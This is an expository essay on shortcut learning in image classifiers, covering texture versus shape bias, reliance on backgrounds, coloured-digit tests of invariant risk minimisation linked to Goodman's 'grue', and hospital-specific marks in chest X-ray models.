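Geirhos and colleagues attributed the preference for texture to the training photographs, and Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) examined this explanation in more detail in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*. They first trained networks on images with conflicting cues, using shape labels in some runs and texture labels in others. One set of images showed large letters made of small copies of another letter. The networks learned to classify by shape at least as easily as by texture, so their design did not prevent them from learning shape.

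The way training images are cropped affects how much a classifier relies on shape. Developers usually cut a random piece out of each photograph, sometimes as little as 8 per cent of its area, and enlarge it to full size. A random piece of a cat photograph often shows fur but not the cat's outline. When Hermann and colleagues cropped from the centre instead, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5 to 28.4 per cent.

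Combining changes worked better. Distorting the colours and adding blur and noise to some of the training images raised the score to 36.1 per cent. Limiting the random crops to at least 64 per cent of the picture raised it to 48.7, and stronger distortions and longer training raised it to 62.2. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell from 76.6 to 71.1 per cent over the whole series, but accuracy on hand-drawn sketches of the same classes rose from 22.4 to 30.5.

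Kayyam (2026), in *CNNs Don't See Shape*, disputes that training is the main cause. He argues that convolution itself favours local detail and that more data will not change this. He trained small networks on squares filled with stripes and circles filled with dots, so that either cue was enough to identify the class. When he swapped the fillings, the networks classified the images by texture.

This shows that networks can prefer texture when both cues fit the training data perfectly. It is weaker evidence that convolution in particular causes this preference, because his comparison networks without convolution also did better with texture alone than with shape alone. A modified network that keeps most of its units inactive relied more on shape in this task, but the benefit did not carry over to textured digits and clothing.

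### Taking one cue away at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) challenge the texture claim most directly in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They object that the texture pictures also contained colour and bits of shape, and that people clicked on silhouette icons, which may have biased them towards shape.

They also point out that style transfer adds texture to both the object and the background, which gives extra evidence for the texture category. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) supports this objection. Removing the background texture raised ordinary networks' shape bias about as much as stylised training did.

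Burgert and colleagues avoided conflicts between cues altogether. They took 800 ordinary photographs from 16 categories and weakened one cue at a time. To disrupt shape, they cut each picture into a grid and shuffled the pieces, using a 3-by-3 grid for overall shape and a 6-by-6 grid for the shapes of parts. A filter smoothed away texture while keeping most edges, and conversion to greyscale removed colour. Twenty people took part, choosing from written category names instead of icons. The table gives accuracy as a share of accuracy on the unaltered photographs:

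| | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The standard ResNet-50 kept most of its accuracy when texture was removed but lost nearly three-quarters of it in the 6-by-6 shuffle, which leaves texture almost untouched. Burgert and colleagues concluded that such networks rely mainly on local shape, such as the contours of an ear or a wheel. Modern training greatly reduced this dependence. CLIP, which learned by matching pictures with captions, scored close to people in every column.

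Both studies could be right, because they measure different things. The cue-conflict test measures preference, meaning which cue the classifier follows when two cues indicate different classes. Suppression measures reliance, meaning how much accuracy drops when a cue is missing.

In an invented example, a network adds up points for each category. The outline of a car gives 2 points to "car". Painted metal gives 3 points to "car" and 3 to "truck", and elephant skin gives 3 points to "elephant". Smoothing away the metal in a photograph of a car leaves "car" ahead by 2 to 0. Scrambling the outline instead leaves "car" and "truck" tied at 3, so the network has to guess. Suppressing one cue at a time therefore suggests that the network relies on shape. But replacing the metal with elephant skin puts "elephant" ahead of "car" by 3 to 2, which suggests that the same network relies on texture.

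A further problem is that the two kinds of suppression may not be equally severe. A shuffle might simply do more damage than a smoothing filter. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to put them on one scale. They described each image by a fixed set of hand-designed measurements and calculated

J = spread between categories / spread within categories

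The damage done by an alteration is then 1 − J(altered) / J(original). A score of 0 means the categories are as easy to tell apart as before. The study compared blur, which removes texture, with a warping of the image that disrupts shape. At equal damage, all five convolutional networks tested lost more accuracy from blur than from warping, which suggests that they rely more on texture than on shape after all.

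This result doesn't settle the dispute, because Jiang and colleagues changed the alterations as well as the scale. They replaced the edge-preserving filter with plain blur, which also damages shape, and the shuffle with warping. Even before they matched the damage, blur hurt four of the five networks more than warping did. Much of the reversal may therefore come from the choice of alterations. Kayyam found that the two methods agreed on his striped squares and dotted circles, but these are much simpler than photographs.

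### Where the gap with people stands

A gap between networks and people remains, but its size depends on the test, and the original cue-conflict images are a doubtful measure of it. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked people to identify the shapes and textures in these images, and measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Agreement was 0.73 for shape but only 0.29 for texture. People may therefore have scored 96 per cent partly because they could not identify some of the textures.

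Kim and colleagues built a new set of images that show each cue in a purer form, and scored networks by how highly they rank the right label among all their classes. On this measure, ResNet-50's texture bias was 0.49, almost exactly neutral, compared with 0.77 on the old images. Larger models trained on far more pictures, such as OpenCLIP and DINOv2, leaned towards shape. However, the new score reflects how well a network can use each cue, so it doesn't directly replace a test of which cue a network follows when the two conflict.

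Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in words, fall between older networks and people on the original test. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) found in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* that these models chose shape between 52.9 and 73.8 per cent of the time when picking from a list. Rewording the instructions could shift one model's score only within a range of 49 to 72 per cent.

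Special training can close most of the gap on this test. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) imitated the development of human eyesight by training networks on blurred, low-contrast, nearly colourless pictures that gradually improved to adult quality. On a collection of 1.5 million images, this raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 34 to 90 per cent. A milder version reached 70 per cent and was slightly more accurate than the standard network on ordinary images. Contrast mattered most, and shuffling the stages of development weakened the effect.

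*Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) also reports that standard networks still classify mostly by texture, and that adding language to their training shifts them markedly towards shape. *The Shape of Events* (2026) achieved a similar shift with data from event cameras, which record changes in brightness. It describes the result as a change of preference and, citing Burgert and colleagues, does not claim that the networks rely less on texture.

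A high shape bias doesn't guarantee that a network can recognise an overall shape. Lu and colleagues also used pictures of scenes whose parts together form a hidden shape, which people see easily. A ResNet-50 trained on stylised images recognised the shape in 14.3 per cent of the pictures, and a standard ResNet-50 in 8.7 per cent. Their best network reached 36.2 per cent. Among commercial and open models told to look for the shape, GPT-4o scored 15.2 per cent, Gemini 2.0 Flash 21.2 and Llama 4 Scout 12.5. Newer models may well do better.

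In the most recent comparison with people, *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) combined the coarse content of one picture with the fine detail of another. People named the coarse picture 79.5 per cent of the time, while four vision-language models named it between 42.1 and 60.4 per cent of the time. Telling the models to go by the coarse picture raised their range only to between 56.5 and 67.5 per cent. The result suggests that current models still give fine detail more weight than people do, although coarse content is not the same as shape.

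*Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) notes, however, that models now outperform people on some kinds of corrupted image.

### Whether the texture answer is a mistake

"Has elephant skin" is an ordinary predicate that, unlike "grue", people have long projected successfully. If a network goes wrong here, the fault must lie in the hypothesis that whatever has elephant skin is an elephant, which can be a poor rule even though its predicate is well entrenched. Entrenchment doesn't help anyone choose between this hypothesis and its rival about shape, because "is shaped like an elephant" is a familiar predicate too.

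The texture hypothesis also has a lot of evidence behind it. In nature, the texture of elephant skin is a reliable sign of an elephant. Hermann and colleagues point out that a network has to use texture to tell apart the many ImageNet dog breeds that have similar shapes. Burgert and colleagues found that networks trained on aerial and satellite images lost much of their accuracy when texture was smoothed away, probably because fields and housing estates look like textures from above. The link between texture and category is therefore a real regularity, rather than a contrivance or an artefact of one network's processing. People can see texture but give it little weight when they name objects.

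The cue-conflict images deliberately break this regularity. A program pairs shapes with textures at random, so an animal's shape no longer predicts its skin. A network that labels a cow on a beach "camel" is wrong about a real animal, but a picture of a cat with elephant skin shows no real animal for the label to match. Gavrikov and colleagues wrote in 2024 that, based on information alone, either label would be correct. The scoring rule also counts both labels as decisions and measures only the balance between them. Kayyam similarly argues that networks which prefer texture are not cheating, because their behavior follows from their design and training.

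The texture rule makes mistakes when a real object's surface looks unusual. It can misclassify an elephant covered in mud, or a cat photographed through fog that hides its fur. Tests on blurred or foggy photographs are therefore better evidence against the rule than tests on cue-conflict images. The shape rule also makes mistakes. It can classify a hedge clipped into the shape of an elephant as an elephant, even though the leaves show that it is a plant.

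Yet someone who sees a picture of that hedge may well call it an elephant, just as people call a pencil drawing of a cat "a cat". If a classifier's job is to predict the word people would use for a picture, "elephant" is the wrong answer for the cat with elephant skin, because nearly everyone who names either animal says "cat". If its job is to identify the animal in front of the camera, that picture has no right answer. We can't tell from the training labels which job the network has, because the right word is the same for both in most photographs.

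## Backgrounds and coloured digits

Unlike fur and elephant skin, grass and sand aren't part of the animal in the picture, but they often predict the label because people photograph things where they usually find them.

### Cows on beaches and animals at new sites

In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) gave photographs of cows to a commercial image-labelling service. It labelled a cow in an Alpine pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For two pictures of cows by the sea, "cow" was not among the top five labels. One got labels such as "water" and "seashore", and the other got "mammal" and "beach".

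Three photographs illustrate a problem but don't measure it, so Beery and colleagues turned to camera traps, which biologists fix in place and animals trigger by their heat or movement. No photographer picks the scene, and the background at each site hardly changes. The team used 57,868 images from 20 sites in the American Southwest. They trained a network on pictures from ten sites, then tested it on pictures taken at those sites on other days and on pictures from nine of the others.

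The network mislabelled 19.06 per cent of the images from familiar sites and 41.04 per cent of those from new ones. When the team cropped each image to the animal and retrained the network, the error rates fell to 8.14 and 19.56 per cent.

Each site had its own mix of species, so a network that recognises the scenery can use it to help guess the animal, but only at sites it has already seen. Cropping removes most of the scenery and roughly halves both errors. The error still more than doubles at new sites, so the background is probably not the whole explanation. A crop keeps a little of the surroundings, and the sites also differ in lighting, camera type and camera angle.

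### Swapping the backgrounds

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) sorted part of ImageNet into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and fish, and separated the object in each photograph from its background. In one version of the images, they covered the object with strips of the surrounding background. In others, they pasted the object onto a background from a different photograph.

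Networks trained only on backgrounds labelled about 40 to 50 per cent of test images correctly, compared with 11 per cent for guessing. A small part of this accuracy may come from the size of the covered area, which indicates how large the object was. A network trained only on objects against black still scored about 23 per cent on the background-only images.

To find out how much a wrong background hurts, Xiao and colleagues compared objects on backgrounds from the same class with objects on backgrounds from a random class. Both versions contain the same cut-and-paste marks, so the difference between them measures the effect of the background's class. These are the results for two ResNet-50 networks, one trained on the nine classes and the other on all of ImageNet:

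| Test images | Trained on nine classes | Trained on all of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 96.3% | 96.2% |
| Background from the same class | 89.9% | 82.3% |
| Background from a random class | 75.6% | 76.3% |
| Background only | 43.6% | 17.8% |

The random backgrounds lowered the first network's accuracy by 14.3 points and the second's by 6.0. Across all the architectures tested, the drop was between about 13 and 22 points for networks trained on the nine classes, and between 6 and 14 for those trained on ImageNet. Xiao and colleagues found that neither ImageNet's larger number of classes nor its larger number of images explained much of the difference.

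For 87.5 per cent of the objects, the researchers found at least one background that made a network assign the image to the background's class. One insect background did this for 52 per cent of the non-insect objects, though most backgrounds did so far less often.

Xiao and colleagues also estimated that a standard network needs the background to classify about 35 per cent of the images correctly. This estimate is probably too high. They counted an image if the network classified the original correctly but failed when the object had a random background. Such a failure could mean that the object alone wasn't enough, but the new background or the cutting and pasting could also have misled the network.

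More accurate networks were better at using backgrounds and also harder to mislead with them. Between the least and the most accurate of five ImageNet networks, accuracy on backgrounds alone rose from 15.7 to 20.6 per cent, while the accuracy lost to random backgrounds fell from 13.6 to 7.8 points. These findings are compatible because a network that extracts more from the background may extract even more from the object, and so classify by the object when the two conflict.

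Adversarial training did not reduce the drop in accuracy caused by random backgrounds. This makes sense because a background is usually a robust feature, and a tiny perturbation can't change one background into another, such as a meadow into a beach.

### Newer models

The effect persists in more recent networks. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, tested 35 image models, including versions of CLIP. They removed the objects from 1,137 ImageNet photographs, filled the gaps with a program, and pasted in other objects that ranged from likely to very unlikely in that scene. Accuracy fell steadily as the objects became less likely, with a total drop of 9 to 19 points between the most and least likely objects.

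The range depends on how one measures similarity between classes. A classifier's last layer has a list of weights for each class, and Bersch and colleagues treated two classes as close if their lists were similar, averaged over ten networks. Distances taken from a hierarchy of word meanings, or from CLIP's representation of the class names, gave curves of a different shape. The steady decline therefore depends on using a measure of similarity that networks learn from images, which need not match the one people use. Distances based on networks trained in other ways reproduced the decline, so it isn't specific to those ten networks.

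Natural scenes mostly lowered accuracy when the object didn't fit, but in some human-made settings accuracy rose as the object became less likely to appear there. The models were 12 to 16 points less accurate on plain backgrounds than on the original photographs, so the usual context was helping them.

Given only the backgrounds, six representative models still identified the missing object 13.3 per cent of the time, out of 1,000 possible classes. That figure may be partly due to the program that filled the gaps where the objects had been. Xiao and colleagues had avoided such programs because one might learn to fill a gap in a picture of a flower with an insect. Bersch and colleagues had people supervise the filling, which reduces this risk but may not remove subtler traces of the missing object.

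Vision-language models are trained on far more varied pictures but also rely on context, though not all in the same way. *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026) found that LLaVA recognised objects more often without the scene (71 per cent) than with it (62 per cent), while InternVL recognised them more often with the scene (91 per cent) than without it (76 per cent). *ORIC* (2025) reports that objects in unexpected settings remained a key weakness across 20 such models. *Stranger Things* (2026) calls the tendency to trust familiar surroundings over the object itself "typicality bias".

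The largest set of everyday examples comes from *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025). The researchers searched 11,225 picture questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly for mistakes caused by a misleading association. For example, the model answers that it is raining when a person holds an umbrella in bright sunshine, and it mistakes somebody walking with ski poles for a skier. The researchers found 124 types of association and generated ten new pictures of each.

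None of the 15 models that Yang and colleagues tested, including o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, got more than 37.9 per cent of the original 124 questions right, while guessing would get 40.7 per cent. This comparison puts the models at a disadvantage, because the questions were chosen because GPT-4o got them wrong, and models with similar training probably share many of its mistakes. On the generated pictures, the models scored between 23.4 and 51.5 per cent, compared with 64.0 to 85.5 per cent on ordinary questions. Even this gap is partly due to selection, since Yang and colleagues kept an association only if it lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 points. All 15 models are from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may do better.

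Some of the weakness is easy to reduce. A warning about misleading features raised GPT-4o's score on the original questions from 16.1 to 41.9 per cent. Further training on the generated pictures raised the score of a small open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, from 35.2 to 78.4 per cent on types of association not in the training set, but its performance on ordinary questions dropped by 14 per cent. Yang and colleagues take this drop as a sign that the model's general performance had depended on the same associations.

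### How much weight context deserves

A good classifier can use the background. Xiao and colleagues note that people use it too, and that it may be necessary when the object is blurred or distorted. How much weight the background should get depends on where the pictures come from.

Suppose a collection has equal numbers of cows and camels, and 95 per cent of the cows but only 5 per cent of the camels stand on grass. Grass is then 19 times as likely with a cow as with a camel. Suppose also that a blurred picture shows an animal on grass, with an outline that is nine times as likely for a camel as for a cow. If the two clues are independent for each kind of animal, the odds are 19 to 9 in favour of a cow. A classifier that labels such pictures "cow" is therefore right about 68 per cent of the time, more often than if it followed the outline.

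In another country, 60 per cent of the cows and 30 per cent of the camels might stand on grass. Grass there is only twice as likely with a cow as with a camel, so the odds for the same picture are 9 to 2 in favour of a camel. Grass is still evidence for a cow, but a classifier that gives it the old weight will get this picture wrong.

Waterbirds, a well-known test, is an extreme case of this problem. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made it by pasting birds onto pictures of water or forest. *Just Train Twice* (2021) reports that 95 per cent of the waterbirds in the training set are on water and 95 per cent of the landbirds are on land, while in the test set each kind is split evenly between water and land. A rule that only checks for water therefore scores 95 per cent in training and 50 per cent in the test.

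One remedy is to make the background uninformative during training. When Xiao and colleagues trained a network on objects with random backgrounds, its accuracy on such images rose by 17.3 points, though it did somewhat worse on the original photographs. This works only if someone already knows that the background is the problem and can separate it from the object. A more ambitious approach, which researchers developed on much simpler images, is to have the training algorithm identify the unreliable features.

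### Digits in red and green

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, started with MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits in shades of grey. They turned it into a problem with two labels as follows:

1. Give each image the label 0 if the digit is between 0 and 4, and the label 1 if it is between 5 and 9.
2. Switch the label of each image with a probability of 25 per cent.
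3. Colour the digit red if its label is now 1 and green if it is 0, but swap the colours with a probability that depends on the environment.

An environment here is a set of images collected under the same conditions. The probability of a swap was 20 per cent in the first training environment, 10 per cent in the second, and 90 per cent in the test. Two simple rules then have these accuracies:

| Rule | First training environment | Second training environment | Both, equal sizes | Test |
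|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the colour | 80% | 90% | 85% | 10% |
| Follow the shape | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

A learner that only tries to maximise its training accuracy will follow colour. In the pooled training images, colour is right and shape wrong 0.85 × 0.25 = 21.25 per cent of the time, while shape is right and colour wrong only 0.15 × 0.75 = 11.25 per cent of the time. Colour is therefore the better guide whenever the two disagree, and a rule that also uses shape can't be more accurate than one that uses colour alone.

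This makes the example harder than the one with pastures and deserts, where both rules fitted the training photographs equally well. Here, the rule that will fail fits the training data better, and more images from the same two environments would only add to the evidence for it.

### One classifier for every environment

Colour predicts the label correctly 80 per cent of the time in one training environment and 90 per cent in the other, while shape does so 75 per cent of the time in both. This difference hints that colour is the less stable predictor, but pooling the environments hides it. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that developers usually lose such information when they shuffle their data before splitting it, and that shuffling is "something that we do, not something that Nature does for us".

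Their method, invariant risk minimisation, keeps the environments separate. It looks for a representation Φ, which is a way of summarising each image, and a classifier w that turns the summary into an answer. They should together minimise

Σ Rᵉ(w ∘ Φ)

where Rᵉ is the average penalty in environment e and the sum runs over the training environments. The condition is that w must be the best possible classifier for Φ in each environment taken separately.

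A summary that records only colour fails this condition because no single classifier based on it is best in both environments. The best guess for a red digit is 1 in both, but cross-entropy also depends on the probability the classifier gives to that guess. The best probability is 0.8 in the first environment and 0.9 in the second. For a summary that records only shape, the best probability is 0.75 in both.

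Checking this condition exactly is too hard for a neural network, so Arjovsky and colleagues replaced it with a second penalty. The training program minimises

Σ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · (slope of Rᵉ)² ]

where Φ is now the whole network. The slope measures how quickly the ordinary penalty would change if one multiplied the network's output score by a number slightly above 1, which makes its answers more confident. If the network is already as confident as it should be in an environment, the slope there is zero. The number λ determines how much the slopes matter.

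A network that uses only colour might give its answer a probability of 0.85, its average accuracy across the two environments. It is then too confident in the first environment, where the slope is about +0.087, and not confident enough in the second, where the slope is about −0.087. A network that uses only shape and gives its answer a probability of 0.75 has a slope of zero in both, but its ordinary penalty is higher, at 0.56 per image compared with 0.42. With these figures, the shape network has the lower total only if λ is above about 19.

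Arjovsky and colleagues reported these accuracies:

| Method | Training environments | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey digits | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible rule based on shape | 75% | 75% |

The new method got most of the way to the result for grey digits, from which the researchers had removed the colour by hand. It gave up about 17 points of training accuracy to do so. (The first network's 87.4 per cent is above the 85 per cent that any rule based on colour and shape can reach, so it must also have memorised some of its training images.)

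### Choosing the settings fairly

Somebody has to pick λ, along with other settings such as the size of each training step. Developers normally try several values and keep the one that does best on held-out images. Two members of the original team examined this step a year later. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, trained 45,900 networks to compare ordinary training with eight methods designed for new environments, and chose the settings for all of them in the same ways. These are the accuracies on the coloured digits with the colours reversed:

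| Images used to choose the settings | Ordinary training | Invariant risk minimisation |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out images from the training environments | 10.0% | 10.1% |
| A training environment left out in turn | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Images from the test environment | 30.0% | 65.2% |

The advantage appears only when the developer can choose settings using data from the environment that is supposed to be unknown. On held-out images from the training environments, colour predicts the label better than shape does, so choosing the most accurate network means choosing settings that let it use colour. Holding out one of the two training environments instead doesn't solve the problem, because the method then has only one environment to learn from and nothing to compare it with.

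The other six collections in the comparison included photographs from Beery and colleagues' camera traps, with each site as an environment. When the researchers chose the settings without consulting the test site, ordinary training scored 47.2 per cent on sites left out of training and invariant risk minimisation scored 47.9. Averaged over all seven collections, the scores were 67.0 and 66.0. No method beat ordinary training by more than one point on average, however the researchers chose the settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz leave open the possibility that such methods can help, but argue that every method assumes some pattern will stay the same in new environments and that nobody can test this assumption in advance. They also argue that each method should come with its own procedure for choosing settings.

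### Too few environments

In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) asked when the method would succeed with unlimited data. In their mathematical model, some features have the same relation to the label in every environment, while others, called environmental features, have a relation that varies. When an image is a linear mixture of these features, the method reliably finds only the stable ones if there are more training environments than environmental features, and not otherwise.

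A small invented example shows why. Suppose that two environmental features, the greenness of the ground and the blueness of the sky, agree with the label "cow" to these degrees, with the same amount of random variation everywhere:

| | Greenness | Blueness | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First country | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| Second country | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| Third country | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 |

With pictures from only the first two countries, each feature is unstable but their sum looks perfectly stable. The method would keep the sum, because it passes the test and lowers the penalty. Pictures from the third country show that the sum is unstable too. With a thousand environmental features, there are many more such combinations, and ruling them all out would take more than a thousand environments. The coloured digits have only one environmental feature and two training environments, which may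 be why the method can do so well on them.

Rosenfeld and colleagues also proved that, with too few environments, some predictors that use only environmental features satisfy the method's condition and can have a lower training error than the best predictor based on stable features.

When the mixture isn't linear, having many training environments no longer protects against reliance on environmental features. Rosenfeld and colleagues built a predictor that uses only the stable features on images close to those in the training environments, and all the features on everything else. It gets a nearly perfect score on the practical version of the method. In an environment far enough from the training ones, it behaves almost exactly like an ordinary network, and if the environmental features have reversed, it gets nearly everything wrong. This predictor has the same structure as "grue", so no amount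 of evidence from the examined cases counts against it. The only defence is for the training environments to cover nearly the whole range of possible ones, and then, as Rosenfeld and colleagues note, ordinary training should do just as well.

A network's inductive biases also matter. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) swapped the roles in the coloured digits, so that colour was the stable clue and shape the unstable one. Although both versions have one stable and one unstable clue, one of the failures of invariant risk minimization was clearest in the swapped version, because a network processes colours and shapes differently.

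### Who decides what counts as an environment

These are problems with one method, and a better one might avoid some of them. The idea behind the method is more general, and it offers an answer to Goodman. Perhaps a feature is projectible if its relation to the label is stable across environments. Arjovsky and colleagues compare this with Newton's theory of gravitation, which people trust partly because the same equations describe a falling apple and the orbits of the planets.

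If projectibility depends on the situation, as Thorn and Schurz hold, then stability is not necessary for projection. Someone who will only classify digits from the second training environment should use colour, which predicts the label correctly 90 per cent of the time there. Likewise, the scenery in front of a fixed camera can remain useful for predicting which animals will pass it.

Stability isn't sufficient either, as Goodman's example shows. The thousand emeralds examined before t are all grue as well as green, so "grue" is as stable as "green" however we divide them, whether by country, mine or size.

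The division itself also needs a justification. Arjovsky and colleagues warn that two random halves of a collection are too alike to reveal anything, while splitting it by an arbitrary variable can destroy the very stability that one is looking for. The coloured digits make it easy to do this on purpose. Pool 20,000 training images, half from each environment. Shape matches the label in 15,000 of them and fails to match in 5,000. Now divide them again, ignoring where they came from:

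| New environment | Shape matches | Shape doesn't match | Accuracy of shape | Accuracy of colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9,000 | 1,000 | 90% | 85% |
| B | 6,000 | 4,000 | 60% | 85% |

If we pick the images at random within each column, colour predicts the label correctly 85 per cent of the time in both groups. The same 20,000 images, with the same labels, now make colour look stable and shape look unstable. A method that searches for stable features should keep colour, and it will then score 10 per cent in the test.

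Grouping the images by whether a digit's shape matches its label is as contrived as describing emeralds as "grue", and real environments are things like countries, cameras and years. But a natural division can have the same effect. Suppose two people labelled the digits, one carefully and the other carelessly, and someone then coloured each digit according to its label. Shape might match the careful person's labels 90 per cent of the time and the careless person's 60 per cent, while colour matches both equally well. Dividing the images by who labelled them would be sensible, but it would favour colour.

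Arjovsky and colleagues' theory excludes this case, because it allows only environments in which the label keeps the same average relation to its causes. But to apply that condition, one must already know that shape is a cause of the label and that its relation to the label hasn't changed, which the method was supposed to discover. A program can't avoid the problem by working out the environments itself, because Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) showed in *ZIN* that learning stable features without a given division of the data into environments is "fundamentally impossible" unless one adds further assumptions or information. Even a given division may not help. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) tried two ways of dividing another set of coloured digits, and invariant risk minimisation did no better than ordinary training with either.

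In the example of the two labellers, if the next images come from a third labeller and are coloured in the same way, colour will again be right 85 per cent of the time, and shape may do much worse. Colour fails only if the colouring changes, and the colouring did not vary in those two environments. So stability across environments supports projecting a feature to further environments that differ in the same ways as the ones already sampled. Whether a new environment differs only in those ways is another inductive question, and we cannot settle it from the feature's stability so far.

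## Chest X-rays, hospital marks and patients' race

Hospitals differ in their patients, machines and practices, so testing a chest X-ray classifier at a new hospital can show whether the patterns it learned still hold there. Networks trained to detect pneumonia or COVID-19 relied partly on marks that identified the hospital, which didn't help them elsewhere. But networks trained to predict patients' self-reported race stayed accurate at new hospitals, even though radiologists can't see anything in the images that indicates race.

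### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained networks of the same design on images from the NIH, Mount Sinai, or both, then tested each network on patients left out of training and on the Indiana images.

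They measured the network's performance by its AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the network gives a higher score to a randomly chosen image with pneumonia than to a randomly chosen image without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Training images | NIH test | Mount Sinai test | Both tests pooled | Indiana test |
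|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

At each hospital separately, the network trained on both collections did about as well as the one trained only there. The apparent large improvement to 0.931 in the bottom row comes from comparing images from different hospitals. The labels recorded pneumonia in 34.2 per cent of the Mount Sinai images, 1.2 per cent of the NIH images and 1.0 per cent of the Indiana images. Most of the Mount Sinai images came from portable machines, which staff use for patients too ill to travel to the radiology department. The program that labelled these images also counted pneumonia as present when a radiologist's report only raised it as a possibility.

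Mount Sinai therefore supplied 91 per cent of the pneumonia images in the two collections, and the NIH supplied 80 per cent of the images without pneumonia. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, without using anything in the images themselves, gives an AUC of 0.861 on the pooled test.

A network can only follow this rule if it can recognise the hospital. Another network correctly identified the source of 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images. One clue was a metal marker that technicians place in the corner of the picture to show left and right, but the network didn't need it. When Zech and colleagues divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough on their own to identify the source with at least 95 per cent certainty. They suggest that hospitals leave subtle traces when they take, process and compress their images.

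To test whether networks exploit such traces, Zech and colleagues built five collections, each containing 10,000 patients per hospital. The collections all had an overall pneumonia rate of 5 per cent and differed only in how the cases were divided between the two hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | Both tests pooled | Indiana test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
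| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The better the hospital predicted pneumonia, the better the networks did on the pooled test and the worse they did in Indiana. The Indiana result is less certain because only 39 images there showed pneumonia. The lowest score, 0.641, has a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.552 to 0.730. In the natural data, the network trained on both hospitals had the highest Indiana score of the three. The clearest harm in that data was therefore that the network's pooled test score of 0.931 overstated how well it would do elsewhere.

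Mount Sinai's patients really were more likely to have pneumonia on their records, so the link between hospital and pneumonia wasn't contrived or produced by the network's processing. Anyone who kept pooling images from these two hospitals could project the link to new patients, as long as the hospitals' patient populations and labelling stayed the same. The link is useless in Indiana because all the images there come from the same source.

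One response is to train a separate classifier for each hospital instead of a universal one. In MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*, the researcher Haoran Zhang advises hospitals to train models on their own data when they have enough. This removes differences between hospitals but not those within one. Zech and colleagues found that a network could tell Mount Sinai's inpatient wards from its emergency department in all 6,254 test images. The two used machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images had inverted colours, so air appeared white. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1 per cent) than in the emergency department (32.8 per cent).

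### Text markers and shoulders in COVID-19 images

In early 2020, several teams reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in the same way to find out what such networks had learned. The 408 positive images came from figures in scientific papers and other online sources, while the negative images came from a single NIH collection that predated the pandemic. Any systematic difference between the two sources, such as the style of the lettering, therefore matched the diagnosis perfectly.

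The networks did well on held-out images from these sources but lost half of their predictive performance on images from hospitals around Valencia in Spain. DeGrave and colleagues then trained networks on the Spanish images, expecting fewer shortcuts because both the positive and negative cases came from one region. These networks also did well on held-out images from their own source and poorly on images from elsewhere. Simpler networks had the same problem, as did networks tested only against cases in which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, so differences in what counted as a positive case probably didn't cause the drop.

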